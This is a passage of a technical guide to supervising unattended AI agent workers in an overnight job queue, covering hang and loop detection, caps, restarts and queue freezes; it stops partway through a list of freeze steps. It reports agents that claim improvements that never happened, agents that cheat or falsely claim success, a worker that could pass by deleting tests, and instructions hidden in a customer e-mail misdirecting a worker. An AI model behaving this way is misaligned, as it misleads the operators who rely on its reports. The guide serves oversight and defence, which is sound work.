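Detecting a hung worker late has little effect on the overnight queue at first, since worker 3 would have finished only two or three jobs in half an hour. But with three workers hung, the remaining five finish 25 jobs an hour while 30 arrive, so the backlog grows by five an hour. The customer whose job worker 3 is holding may have to wait until the hang is detected, because a worker stuck on a call can still renew its lease automatically and so keep the job.

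The delay from a stuck worker matters more when other work depends on it. *When gtimeout Doesn't* (2026) describes a coding agent that hung while waiting for network data. A timeout program should have killed it after 90 minutes but failed, probably because its signal didn't reach every process the agent had started. A separate scheduled check caught the problem two minutes later, and the next stage of the work began as soon as the stuck process was dead. A supervisor should therefore check that a worker has stopped after its time limit expires.

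Declaring a worker stuck too early can destroy its work. While watching a test in May 2026, CleverThis, which runs agents that review code changes, found that its program refreshed the heartbeat only between review sessions, so the heartbeat went stale during a 30-minute review. A watchdog relying on that heartbeat would have killed a healthy worker and left its claim on the job in place. CleverThis changed the program to refresh the heartbeat every time it polls the session's status. It also began recording each round of work at the start instead of the end, so an operator can see what is in progress.

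In another system that assigns programming work to agents, the watchdog killed an agent that was waiting for a person (thejustinwalsh, 2026, *fix(dispatcher): self-heal a blocked agent that doesn't exit cleanly*). The agent resumed work at 18:41, then recorded in a file that it was blocked and needed an answer. It should have exited then, but it kept running and went quiet. At 19:00 the watchdog killed it for inactivity and marked the job as failed. At about 22:41 a separate four-hour timer expired, and the resulting clean-up deleted the agent's working copy of the code. The person's reply allowing the agent to continue could no longer resume the job.

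These are individual faults that developers wrote up while fixing them, so they don't show how often watchdogs make this mistake. In the second case, the supervisor could have avoided the mistake by checking for the file before acting on the silence. The clean-up did more damage than the kill because it removed the work the agent needed to continue. After the fix, the watchdog still ends a quiet session when it finds such a file, but it keeps the working copy and lets the person's reply restart the job.

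## How can a busy worker be found to be getting nowhere?

A looping worker passes all of these checks. To find it, the supervisor has to compare the worker's steps with one another and, in harder cases, check whether those steps have changed anything outside the worker.

### Counting identical calls

The simplest detector looks for tool calls that the worker has already made. The program around the model can do this in four steps:

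1. Before it runs a tool call, it joins the tool's name and arguments into one piece of text, such as "read_file, settings.txt".
2. It computes a hash of that text. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same text and almost certainly different for any other.
3. It adds the hash to a list of the most recent calls and drops the oldest.
4. It raises an alarm if any hash appears on the list too often.

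Write hᵢ for the hash of call i, w for the length of the list and k for the number of repeats allowed. After call n, the rule is:

alarm if, for some value x, at least k of the hashes hₙ₋w₊₁, …, hₙ equal x

If w equals k, the identical calls have to be consecutive. A longer list also catches repeats with other calls in between.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a coding agent called OpenDev that uses k = 3 and w = 20. Bui added the detector after seeing agents repeatedly read the same non-existent file. At the first alarm, OpenDev skips the worker's tool calls for that turn and puts a warning in the record. If the same call comes back, OpenDev stops and asks the user whether to allow the call. Bui included this second stage because a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a halt.

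OpenDev's question works only if somebody is at the keyboard. An unattended worker would wait all night for an answer, and a supervisor that exempts workers waiting for a person would not intervene, so the second alarm has to end the job or page somebody.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow more repetition in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Their program reminds the model to change its approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls in a row. They used the same detector in every experiment, so they didn't measure how much it helps. Bui gives no error rates either, so three and five shouldn't be treated as tested values.

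### Where the rules go wrong

The two rules give quite different results on four invented workers:

| What the worker does | Bui: 3 of the last 20 calls | Fan and colleagues: 5 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Checks once a minute whether a 25-minute build has finished | Alarm after 2 minutes | Reminder after 4 minutes |
| Alternates between the same edit and the same failing test | Alarm at the third edit | No alarm |
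| Makes a new edit each time, then reruns the same test | Alarm at the third test run | No alarm |
| Searches for the same missing answer in new words each time | No alarm | No alarm |

Both rules give the wrong result for the worker that checks the build, because it is doing its job. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, it gets only a reminder, because "still building" isn't a failure. But if the status command returns an error code until the build finishes, the program ends the run at the eighth check, seven minutes in.

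The best remedy is a tool that starts the build, waits in ordinary code and returns when the build ends. The worker then makes one tool call instead of 25, which also saves a model call every minute. If that isn't possible, the operator can exempt the status command from the repeat count and give it its own time limit, such as 30 minutes.

Most programmers fix bugs by rerunning the same test after each edit, so the alarm in the third row is a serious weakness. A worker's calls look the same whether it is removing one fault after another or getting the same error every time. The detector can tell these cases apart if it includes the tool's result in the hash. Three test runs then count as a repeat only if they list the same failures. The program has to remove clock times and durations from the output before hashing, since otherwise no two results would match.

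Including the result doesn't help with the build, because the result is "still building" each time. It also doesn't help with a worker that rewords its searches and gets slightly different pages back.

### Near-identical reasoning

To catch rewording, a detector has to measure similarity. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

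J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a worker writes "The login test still fails, so I will change the timeout" and, one step later, "The login test still fails, so I will raise the timeout". The two sentences share 9 of their 11 distinct words, so J is 82%. If the second sentence were instead "The test for logging in is failing again; increasing the timeout should help", the two would share 3 of 19 distinct words, and J would be 16%. A detector with a threshold of 75% would miss this repetition, even though the plan is the same.

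A lower threshold would catch more paraphrases, but it would also flag workers that describe different steps in similar phrases. A second model could compare the meaning of the steps, but this would add more model calls and another source of mistakes.

More varied behaviour is not a sign of progress either, so a supervisor that rewards variety can favour worse runs. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government AI institutes from several countries ran together. In one test, they raised a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of different tool calls rose by about 142%, and the average score fell by about 39%.

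### How often agents loop

The same exercise provides measured looping rates for two models on security puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer. Seah and colleagues counted two kinds of repetition:

| Behaviour | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row | 28.9% of runs | 12.4% of runs |
| Two consecutive pieces of reasoning with a Jaccard similarity above 75% | 55.3% of runs | 3.6% of runs |

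Seah and colleagues don't name the models, saying only that both are open-source. Dates in their report suggest they ran the tests around mid-2025, so the models are probably more than a year older than those a company would deploy in October 2026. The rates also come from puzzles that the agents often failed, and might be much lower on an ordinary queue of bug fixes. The large difference between the two models is more useful to an operator than either rate, because it means a threshold tuned on one model may not suit its replacement.

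Model F had low rates of repeated calls, but it also gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, often long before it reached its limit. Model E gave up in fewer than 10% of its failed runs, tended to carry on until its budget ran out, and solved more of the puzzles. In one comparison on the easier of the two sets, it averaged 67.5% and Model F averaged 56.5%. A few repeated calls are therefore a poor reason to kill a worker. Large numbers of them are a much worse sign, since the puzzles on which Model E made the most redundant calls had scores at or close to zero.

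In one of the loops, the agent was trying to stop. On turn 71, it wrote "I am giving up. The system is consistently unresponsive to tool calls." and requested the tool for giving up. On turn 72, it did exactly the same. The supervisor needed to notice that the tools had stopped responding, which is a fault in the surrounding system and might affect other workers too. A reminder to try another approach would not have helped this agent.

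### Finding loops in the source code

An operator can also look for loops before a worker ever runs. Hou and colleagues, whose work on infinite agentic loops supplied the bisheng example, built a program called IAL-Scan for this purpose. Hou and colleagues designed it to work in roughly five steps:

1. It reads a project's source code and translates the commands of eight common agent toolkits into one shared vocabulary.
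2. It draws a graph of which step can lead to which other step, including steps that a toolkit triggers behind the scenes.
3. It looks for cycles in the graph that contain a model call, a tool call or a record that keeps growing.
4. It checks whether a fixed limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model removes candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest.

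The first four steps produced 340 candidates. The language model reduced these to 74 findings, and two reviewers confirmed 68 of them. In the six false alarms, a limit existed but was hard to find in the code, for instance because it was a toolkit's default setting.

Of IAL-Scan's 74 alarms, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. These figures don't give its recall, the share of all real loops that it finds. As a partial check, Hou and colleagues had a coding agent and a plain language model search the 264 projects that had produced candidates. These found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects this way, so the 47 projects with confirmed flaws, or 0.7% of the 6,549 scanned, are a minimum. Results also vary a little between runs because the language model doesn't always filter the same way. In three runs on the same projects, IAL-Scan kept 68, 64 and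 60 of the confirmed loops.

The most common flaws were unlimited retries (17 of the 68), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). One of these flaws is in a customer-service assistant that the chip maker NVIDIA published as an example for other developers. If the language model returns an empty reply, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the record and calls the model again, repeating this until the reply isn't empty. The next reply is normally fine, but if the model keeps returning empty ones, perhaps because of a fault at the provider, the loop could run all night.

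IAL-Scan is useful for an operator who writes or adapts the program around the model, because they can add a limit in a few lines of code. It can't find a worker whose program has proper limits but that repeats the same mistake until it reaches them.

### When the worker reports progress

Some workers get nowhere without repeating themselves or hitting an error. They make a new, sensible-looking change at every step and report improvement, while the result stays the same or gets worse. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, call this a "progress mirage" and tested it with an agent that had to improve a website.

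The agent's task was to get more sign-ups, and it could edit the site's landing page, marketing text and sign-up steps. The visitors were simulated. A separate program calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, how large the page was, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was. Park and Choi put this program on a network that the agent couldn't reach, and they checked before each run that the agent was cut off from it.

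In each cycle the agent made a change, and a gate then decided whether to keep it or undo it. Park and Choi compared three gates:

- Self-report: the gate kept the change if the agent had edited the site and explained why the edit would help.
- Judge: a stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It had instructions to reject a change unless the evidence was good, and a warning that decorative additions can reduce sign-ups.
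- Measurement: the gate kept the change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

Each gate had three runs of six cycles, which makes 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. The averages for the three gates were:

| Gate | Kept changes that brought no gain | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
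| Self-report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measurement | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All runs started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The gate in the last row can't keep a change that brings no gain, so the zero in that row is not a finding, and sign-ups there could never fall.

One run with the self-report gate shows how the loss happens. The agent first removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the page with a clear button and dropped another step, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an e-mail field and a quotation with a name attached. Each addition is standard marketing advice, but each one reduced sign-ups, which ended at 91, while the agent's record of the run listed six improvements.

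The judge did better than self-report, but it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements, and all the useless changes it kept had made things worse. Park and Choi argue that a cleverer judge wouldn't solve this, because nothing in the files shows how visitors will react.

Their evidence for this is a second task in which the files did contain the answer. The agent had to meet five written requirements, such as including an e-mail field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge kept no useless changes on this task. Half of the changes kept under self-report still brought no gain, because that gate never compared the agent's claims with the requirements.

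This small preliminary study by two independent researchers used one agent model, one judge model and three runs per gate. The judge kept only about nine changes on the website task, so the 44% is about four changes. Park and Choi also changed their main definition after drafting their plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly zero effect, which would make the rate zero for every gate, because the useless changes that the gates kept on this task all did harm. The new definition is more sensible, and Park and Choi disclose the switch, but the switch is another reason to treat the results as provisional.

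A more basic objection is that Park and Choi wrote the simulator, including the rule that plausible additions do harm. They reply that real websites behave similarly, since by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts expect to work bring no gain or do damage when companies test them. This supports the direction of the result but not its size, which depends on the simulator's settings. The comparison between the two tasks is more convincing than any of the percentages, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

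Other studies that Park and Choi discuss found mixed results. Gabor and colleagues (2025) found that a model that read the transcripts of coding tasks was very good at spotting agents that cheated. Advani (2026) found that no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably detected agents that falsely claimed success, even though a program could have checked the outcome. An operator who can run such a check should therefore do so instead of relying on a model's judgment.

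### What a progress measure should rest on

Any progress measure for an unattended worker needs to come from a separate program, and the agent must be unable to change it. Park and Choi's simulator met both requirements. A count of completed steps, a list of ticked-off subtasks and a worker's estimate that it is "80% done" each fail at least one. Such reports can still be convincing, as Wu's assistant showed when it invented an industry crisis.

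For the jobs in the overnight queue, the measure depends on the type of work:

- Bug fixes: the supervisor runs the tests itself, from a copy that the worker can't edit, and counts the failures. If the worker could edit the tests, it could reduce the number of failures by deleting them.
- Replies to customers: the supervisor checks the mail server's record for a message to the address in the job. It has to compare the addresses, because otherwise worker 5, which is e-mailing the wrong customers, would seem to be the most productive of the eight.
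- Open-ended work, such as a market analysis: there may be nothing to measure before the morning. Park and Choi describe a company whose agent judged its own work for six weeks and accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, mostly for producing new analysis, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat.

Good work doesn't improve the number at every step. A worker that reorganises code may break ten tests before it fixes twelve, and Park and Choi point out that their own measurement gate would reject useful maintenance that leaves sign-ups unchanged. A supervisor can therefore record the best result and raise an alarm only if that record hasn't improved for a set number of steps. If the number of failing tests goes from 12 to 9, then to 15 and then to 7, a supervisor with a ten-step limit lets the worker continue. If the best count is still 9 ten steps after the worker reached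 it, the supervisor has good reason to step in, even if the worker's edits have varied.

The measure can also be too narrow. In one cycle the agent removed the e-mail confirmation step for new users. Sign-ups rose by 7, so the simulator counted the change as an improvement, but the judge rejected it on the grounds that it would only add unverified accounts. Many website owners would agree. A person should therefore check a sample of the finished jobs even when the numbers are good.

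### Caps on steps, time and money

Repetition detectors miss reworded repeats, and some jobs have no outside measure of progress, so every job also needs fixed limits that apply whatever the worker is doing. Fan and colleagues, for example, allow at most 300 steps per task. A worker needs separate limits on steps, time and money because it can reach one while the others look normal. A hung test run can take an hour but count as only one step, while a fast loop can make hundreds of calls in that time.

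Money needs its own cap because the program resends the growing record at every step, so the cost of a job grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds t tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) to the record, then n steps send a total of

t × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step, a job of 40 steps sends 820,000 tokens and a job of 300 steps sends about 45 million. That is 55 times as many tokens for 7.5 times as many steps, though discounts for repeated text and programs that shorten the record reduce the difference.

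Tight caps on run length usually reduce finished work only slightly. In the puzzles that Seah and colleagues used, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. Model E used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on the harder set, but when the testers doubled the budget to 5 million, the success rate hardly changed. Extra tokens brought little benefit beyond a point well below 1 million. Newer models may make better use of a long run, so operators should work out their own figures.

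Seah and colleagues' method is easy to copy. The operator lists past jobs with their outcome and cost, picks a cap, and counts how many of the successful jobs would have finished within it. Repeating this for several caps shows where raising the cap stops adding successful jobs. The method can't show what would have happened beyond the cap in force at the time, so it is sensible to start with a generous one.

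Suppose 98% of the successful jobs in the overnight queue took at most 40 steps, 60 minutes and £1.50. Caps of 60 steps, 90 minutes and £3 per job would leave some room for unusual jobs. A looping worker could then waste at most 90 minutes, in which it would normally have finished seven or eight jobs. But if all 300 jobs looped, the workers could still spend £900, so the whole queue needs a cap too. With normal spending of £120 a night, £200 would be reasonable.

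A cap only works if it covers the whole loop. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave out, switch off or misplace the limits that agent toolkits offer. A limit of 25 turns on an agent doesn't cap the total if another part of the program restarts that agent until a reviewer is satisfied. Retries cause the same problem, because three attempts at £3 each cost £9. The supervisor should therefore keep the totals itself, by job number, and carry them over when a job moves to another worker.

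None of these caps limits harm directly, since a worker can send 60 e-mails in 60 steps. If a job should produce one e-mail, the program that sends e-mail can block a second.

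## When may software restart a worker, and when should it freeze the queue?

When the supervisor finds a crashed, wedged or looping worker, it can restart the worker or freeze the queue. It should usually restart the worker, because many faults are temporary, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded model provider. A restart can fix these in a minute or two while the operator sleeps. A freeze from 02:43 to 07:43 leaves 150 jobs waiting, and there may be nothing wrong with any of them.

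### Supervisors that restart

The best-known design for automatic restarts comes from Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, and from OTP, the libraries that go with it. An Erlang supervisor starts a group of processes, monitors them and restarts any that stop. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* describes three main strategies:

- One for one: the supervisor restarts only the process that stopped.
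- Rest for one: it restarts that process and every process that it started later, since those may depend on it.
- One for all: it restarts the whole group.

"One for one" suits the overnight workers, which don't depend on each other. If each worker used its own web browser that started before it, "rest for one" would restart the worker whenever the browser crashed but leave the browser running if only the worker crashed.

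The supervisor also has a restart limit. If a group needs more than N restarts in T seconds, the supervisor stops every process in it and then itself. The supervisor above it either restarts the group or stops too. The limit prevents a process from crashing and restarting forever for the same reason.

The default limit, one restart in 5 seconds, would be useless for agent workers. A worker that crashes ten minutes into every job never restarts twice within 5 seconds, so it could keep crashing and restarting all night. A limit of three restarts in two hours would stop it at the fourth crash, after about 40 minutes. Limits on different levels also multiply, so if two levels of supervisor each allow 10 restarts, a faulty process can restart 100 times.

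A restart limit only works if the supervisor counts crashes correctly. *Supervision Without Blocking* (Uwejan and Dogdu, 2026) audited a framework that imitates Erlang's supervisors. If someone stopped a process by hand before the supervisor had handled the report of its crash, the supervisor recorded the crash as a manual stop. The crash then didn't count, so a process that kept crashing could exceed the limit.

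### Redelivery, backoff and circuit breakers

Restarting a worker doesn't finish the job it was holding, so the queue has to hand that job out again. bunqueue, a job-queue program, does this as follows, according to bunqueue's *Stall Detection in Depth*:

1. After about 35 to 40 seconds without a heartbeat from the worker, the queue marks the job as stalled.
2. The queue makes the job available again after a delay that normally grows with each attempt.
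3. After three failed attempts, it moves the job to a dead-letter queue, a holding area for jobs that keep failing. The other jobs continue.

If bunqueue stores its data in a database, its count of a job's failed attempts survives a restart of the queue. Without a stored count, a job that crashed the whole system could start again from zero each time.

The growing delay is called backoff. If the first delay is d₁ and the longest allowed is d_max, the delay before retry n is usually

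dₙ = min(d_max, d₁ × 2ⁿ⁻¹)

With a first delay of 1 minute and a maximum of 60, the delays are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 60 minutes. Programmers usually add a random amount to each delay so several workers don't retry at the same moment.

Neither restarts nor redelivery help when the model provider is down, because each new worker calls the same provider. A circuit breaker handles this case. It sits between the workers and the provider and has three states:

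- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after, say, five failures in a row, it rejects every call immediately for two minutes.
- Half-open: it lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another two minutes.

*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) compared a circuit breaker with a method that adjusts the number of retries gradually, and their success rates were within about one percentage point of each other. The breaker was simpler to build, so it is probably the better choice for eight workers, although the paper criticises breakers for being all-or-nothing, since repeated opening and closing can make the load swing. The trial call should be a short question to the model, so that a failed trial has no side effect. A breaker closes by itself, so it pauses the work rather than freezing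 it.

### Two systems built to keep going

Wactorz is a program for agents that watch cameras, power meters and similar devices for months. A language model writes each agent's code, and a supervisor restarts any agent that crashes, with its saved data. Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wactorz* that the delay between restarts grows to minutes and eventually to an hour, but the supervisor never stops restarting the agent. They argue that an outage usually ends, while a retired agent would stay down until somebody noticed. If an agent's code doesn't compile, restarting can't fix it, so the program reports the problem to the user instead.

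In a demonstration by Kasnesis and colleagues, an agent that counted people had instructions to divide by zero when it reached ten. It failed three times in four seconds, a language model rewrote its code, and it continued counting from the right number. However, the repair removed the division, which the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues write that "a repair restores liveness, not intent". They demonstrated a single run and have not systematically measured how often repairs succeed.

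Rig Research's *Story* takes a similar position on coding agents. It considers a stuck agent normal and says the real failure would be needing a person to diagnose it and requeue the job. In one case, an agent lost its connection mid-job and stopped sending heartbeats. A check that runs every 10 minutes detected this, sent a chat message and returned the job to the queue.

The account is more useful as a statement of this principle than as evidence for it, because some of its figures are inconsistent. The check reportedly caught the agent after 47 minutes, but a 30-minute threshold checked every 10 minutes should have caught it within about 40. Three agents reportedly finished 30 jobs in 98 minutes, but at the account's estimate of an hour per job they would have needed ten hours. An operator had to add two of the three agents by hand.

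Both systems are good evidence for automatic recovery when a repeated attempt is harmless. Counting people twice does little damage, and half-finished code doesn't affect customers until somebody releases it. But neither system is evidence that it is safe to recover automatically when the work involves e-mails or payments.

### A job that crashes every worker

Some jobs crash any worker that takes them, for example because an attached file is too large for the computer's memory. Suppose such a job crashes a worker after 5 minutes, and detection and restart take another 2. Without a limit on attempts per job, workers would take it about 85 times in a ten-hour night. If the crashes were spread evenly over the eight workers, each worker would restart only about once an hour and stay within a limit of three restarts in two hours.

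The supervisor therefore has to count failures by job as well as by worker. The pattern also helps it find the cause:

- If one job fails on several workers, the job is probably at fault and belongs in the dead-letter queue.
- If several jobs fail on one worker, the worker or its computer is probably at fault.
- If several jobs fail on several workers, they probably share a cause, such as a bad software update or a provider outage.

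### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can also keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a metastable failure as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the failure condition has ended. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a survey of 22 such failures at 11 organisations and reports that retries helped sustain more than half of them.

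*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a small model. A server can answer 35 requests per time step, and its clients send 30. Clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. After a long enough surge, the server spends much of its capacity on duplicates, so more requests go unanswered and the clients send more duplicates. The backlog keeps growing even after the clients return to 30 new requests per step. In the model, exponential backoff prevents the failure. Serving new requests before retries can also prevent it, without the delay that backoff adds.

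*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the same problem on a real server running language models. New calls arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a surge of less than two minutes. Clients gave up on a call after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. Four attempts per call raise the load from 60% to 240% of capacity, so the overload can sustain itself. None of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer. With retries switched off, service recovered within those 12 minutes.

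Cancelling the server's work on a call once the client had given up raised the share of answered calls to between 13% and 38%, but service still didn't recover in any run. By the time the server started on a retry, that retry was usually about to time out too. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service but left many calls from the surge unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already in progress got every call answered, though some answers came late. Zhang and Wang used three fairly small models and artificial traffic, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial provider.

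Agents can cause a similar collapse without retries. An agent resends its growing record at each step, and the server keeps its earlier calculations in memory to avoid repeating them. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubled the arrival rate of new agent sessions for ten minutes. The calculations no longer all fit in memory, so the server had to repeat some of them. Sessions took longer and piled up, which left even less memory for each. In the following hour, the rate of useful work fell from 138 sessions to 17. In a separate test with a burst of short sessions, ending all the leftover sessions restored service within two minutes. When they were left to finish, the server stayed slow even after the last one had ended.

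Eight workers on their own are unlikely to overload a large provider, but they could easily overload the company's own test server. The remedy in all three studies is to send the server less work. A supervisor that restarts slow workers sends it more, because each new worker has to repeat the steps the old one had finished.

### Repeating the mistake

A restart can also repeat a side effect, as when the customer got two apologies, or repeat the reasoning that led to the failure. A new worker that receives the old worker's record starts with the same wrong conclusions.

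*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same check five times in a row. Letting the agent continue with advice to try something else rescued 8% of the runs. Rewinding both the files and the record to an earlier point, with a note about what had gone wrong, rescued 30%.

On their full set of 82 engineering tasks, they also tested what happens if only one of the two goes back:

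| What goes back to an earlier point | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent continues) | 62.2% |
| The record, but not the files | 43.9% |
| The files, but not the record | 65.9% |
| Both | 87.8% |

The second row matters most to a supervisor. Giving a fresh worker the old worker's half-edited files did worse than letting the old worker continue. A complete restart removes the finished work along with the mistake, and it isn't reliably better than continuing. Complete restarts did somewhat better on the 82 tasks, but on another set of tasks, restarting completely after each failed check completed 70.8%, compared with 78.7% for continuing.

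These results come from older models, and a separate program told the agents when they had failed. The results still support the advice in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), a design proposal for organisations of agents, to restart from the last accepted checkpoint with outside evidence of the error. For the overnight queue, this means discarding uncommitted edits before another worker takes the job. Zhuang and colleagues' method can't take back an e-mail or any other request sent over the network.

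### The AWS outage of October 2025

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage in which automatic recovery went wrong in several ways. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in three stages.

The outage began with the automation that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. One copy of the program was running unusually late and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. It had checked that its list was current only once, before the delay. A second copy then deleted the old list during routine clean-up. This left DynamoDB without any addresses in the region, and the automation couldn't repair the error. Staff restored the addresses by hand after more than two and a half hours.

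A second system, which holds leases on the physical servers that run customers' programs, then got stuck. Many of those leases had expired during the outage, and there were so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers slowed down incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared their queues, and the leases were back about 75 minutes later.

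Finally, health checks began to fail on new servers whose network settings hadn't arrived yet. The automation removed servers from use, put them back when the next check passed, and removed them again. The extra work slowed the health checks, so the system took whole groups of servers out of use, including healthy ones. Engineers switched off this automatic failover at 09:36, which ended the connection errors, and switched it on again at 14:09. AWS also disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

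A report on one outage leaves out the faults that software repaired without anyone noticing, so this doesn't show that automation does more harm than good. Restarts were even part of the fix in the second stage. But the engineers first reduced the incoming work and then restarted machines selectively, while the automation had repeated the same action without checking whether it helped.

### Where to draw the line

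A supervisor should restart a worker if the fault is technical, the job is safe to repeat and the restart limit hasn't been reached. It should freeze the queue if it finds evidence of harm, if an unexplained fault is spreading, if it can no longer monitor the workers, or if restarts have stopped helping. Some faults need neither a simple restart nor a freeze:

| What the supervisor finds | What it should do |
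|---|---|
| A worker has crashed or hung, its job is safe to repeat, and it is within the restart limit | Restart the worker and redeliver the job after a delay |
| One job has failed three times on different workers | Move the job to the dead-letter queue |
| The model provider is down | Open the circuit breaker and make trial calls |
| A worker stopped during a side effect, and nobody can tell whether it took place | Restart the worker, but hold the job for a person |
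| A worker has taken a harmful or unauthorised action | Freeze |
| The same unexplained fault appears in several workers | Freeze |
| The supervisor can't see what the workers are doing | Freeze |
| A worker has reached its restart limit | Freeze that worker, or more if others are affected |

A provider outage tests this rule because it affects every worker at once. If the supervisor treated it as a spreading fault, a ten-minute outage at 02:00 could stop the queue until morning. The argument from Wactorz is right here, because the outage will probably end by itself and workers that can't reach the model can't choose new actions. The supervisor should therefore freeze the queue only if it can't identify the shared cause or the workers are still producing side effects.

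It is less clear whether software should freeze the queue when the monitoring itself fails. If the supervisor crashes and restarts within a minute, it is enough to hold back side effects for that minute without freezing the queue. The right response also depends on the work. Stopping the fruit-fly camera whenever its monitoring failed would only have lost more pictures. There is more reason to stop workers that can e-mail customers, because a delayed e-mail can still be sent later, but one that has reached the wrong person can't be taken back.

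The restart limit should cover all kinds of recovery combined. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposed defence against agents that use up resources, gives all recovery attempts in a run one shared budget, one attempt limit and one deadline. A successful recovery doesn't give the run a new budget. Otherwise, a worker that recovers briefly and fails again could continue indefinitely.

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes that a program must retry a step before it changes the step's settings, and do both before it makes a new plan. This fixed order keeps small faults from causing large changes, but it wastes an attempt when a retry can't work, as with code that doesn't compile. Zhu's proposal is better on this point because it allows retries for temporary faults and sends faults that will recur straight to a higher level. It also stops the whole organisation's work when a fault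 affects several groups.

### Worker 3 and worker 5

The supervisor detects worker 3's hang at 02:15 or 02:40, depending on what the worker was waiting for. The worker was fixing a bug in its own copy of the code, it had sent no e-mails, and this is its first failure of the night. Without waking anyone, the supervisor ends the process, checks that it is dead, discards the unfinished edits and returns the job to the queue after a minute.

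At 02:43 the supervisor finds that worker 5's e-mails are going to addresses that don't match its jobs. If the error comes from a faulty customer list or from instructions hidden in a customer's e-mail, restarting worker 5 could make things worse, because the next worker will read the same list or e-mail. Each job gets three attempts, so workers could send three rounds of wrong messages before the retries ran out. The supervisor therefore freezes the queue. The freeze also has to override any restart in progress, so worker 3's job stays in the queue if no worker has taken it by then.

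### How much to freeze

The freeze should cover everything that might share the cause:

- One worker is enough if the cause is clearly confined to it, such as a damaged disk. The other seven can keep up with the incoming jobs.
- One kind of job is enough if only that kind can cause the harm. If a separate group of workers sent the e-mails, the workers that fix bugs could continue.
- Everything has to stop if the cause is unknown, if the supervisor has lost its view of the workers, or if an attacker may have obtained a password that they share.

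At 02:43 the supervisor has detected that worker 5 sent wrong e-mails, but it has not identified the cause. All eight workers can send e-mail, and the other seven might have the same fault, so the supervisor should freeze the whole queue. If the company gave the e-mail tool to only two workers, the other six could keep fixing bugs during the next such freeze.

Zhu proposes a similar scale of stops for a task, a group and a whole organisation, but lets only a person use the manual stop for the whole organisation. That would be a poor rule for an unattended queue, because the person may be asleep when the harm starts. A supervisor that can stop everything may do so by mistake, but here a mistaken stop only delays the work.

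The number of workers a supervisor can restart in a given period also needs a limit. After the outage, AWS decided to restrict how much capacity one load balancer (a program that spreads traffic over servers) can remove when health checks fail. Similarly, a supervisor for eight workers could restart at most two within ten minutes. If a third seems to need a restart, the supervisor should first check its own network connection and then look for a shared cause.

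## What does it take to freeze a queue so that nothing more happens?

At 02:43 the supervisor decides to freeze the overnight queue because worker 5 is e-mailing the wrong customers. The freeze has to last until somebody lifts it, even if all the computers reboot in the meantime. Several simpler measures look similar but leave gaps:

| Measure | What it does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
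| Request | A message asks the agent to stop | The agent may carry on |
| Pause | Software suspends one worker or one run, to continue later | Other workers continue, and the pause may end by itself |
| Drain | Workers finish their current jobs and take no new ones | Everything the current jobs do |
| Kill | The supervisor ends a worker's process | The queue gives the job to another worker |
| Freeze | The queue hands out no jobs, and nothing lets side effects through | Only what left the system before the freeze |

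A drain is the right choice before a planned software update, because no work is lost. At 02:43 it would be a bad choice, because an average job takes 12 minutes and worker 5 could keep sending wrong e-mails for several more minutes. Killing worker 5 would stop it at once, but another worker would take over the job when the lease ran out.

### The steps of a freeze

A complete freeze has eight steps:

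1. The supervisor writes a lasting freeze record that the workers can't edit.
2. The queue stops handing out jobs.
3. The queue stops returning jobs to other workers when leases run out.
4. Databases refuse late writes from workers that are still running.
5. A gate holds outgoing side effects, such as e-mails and payments.
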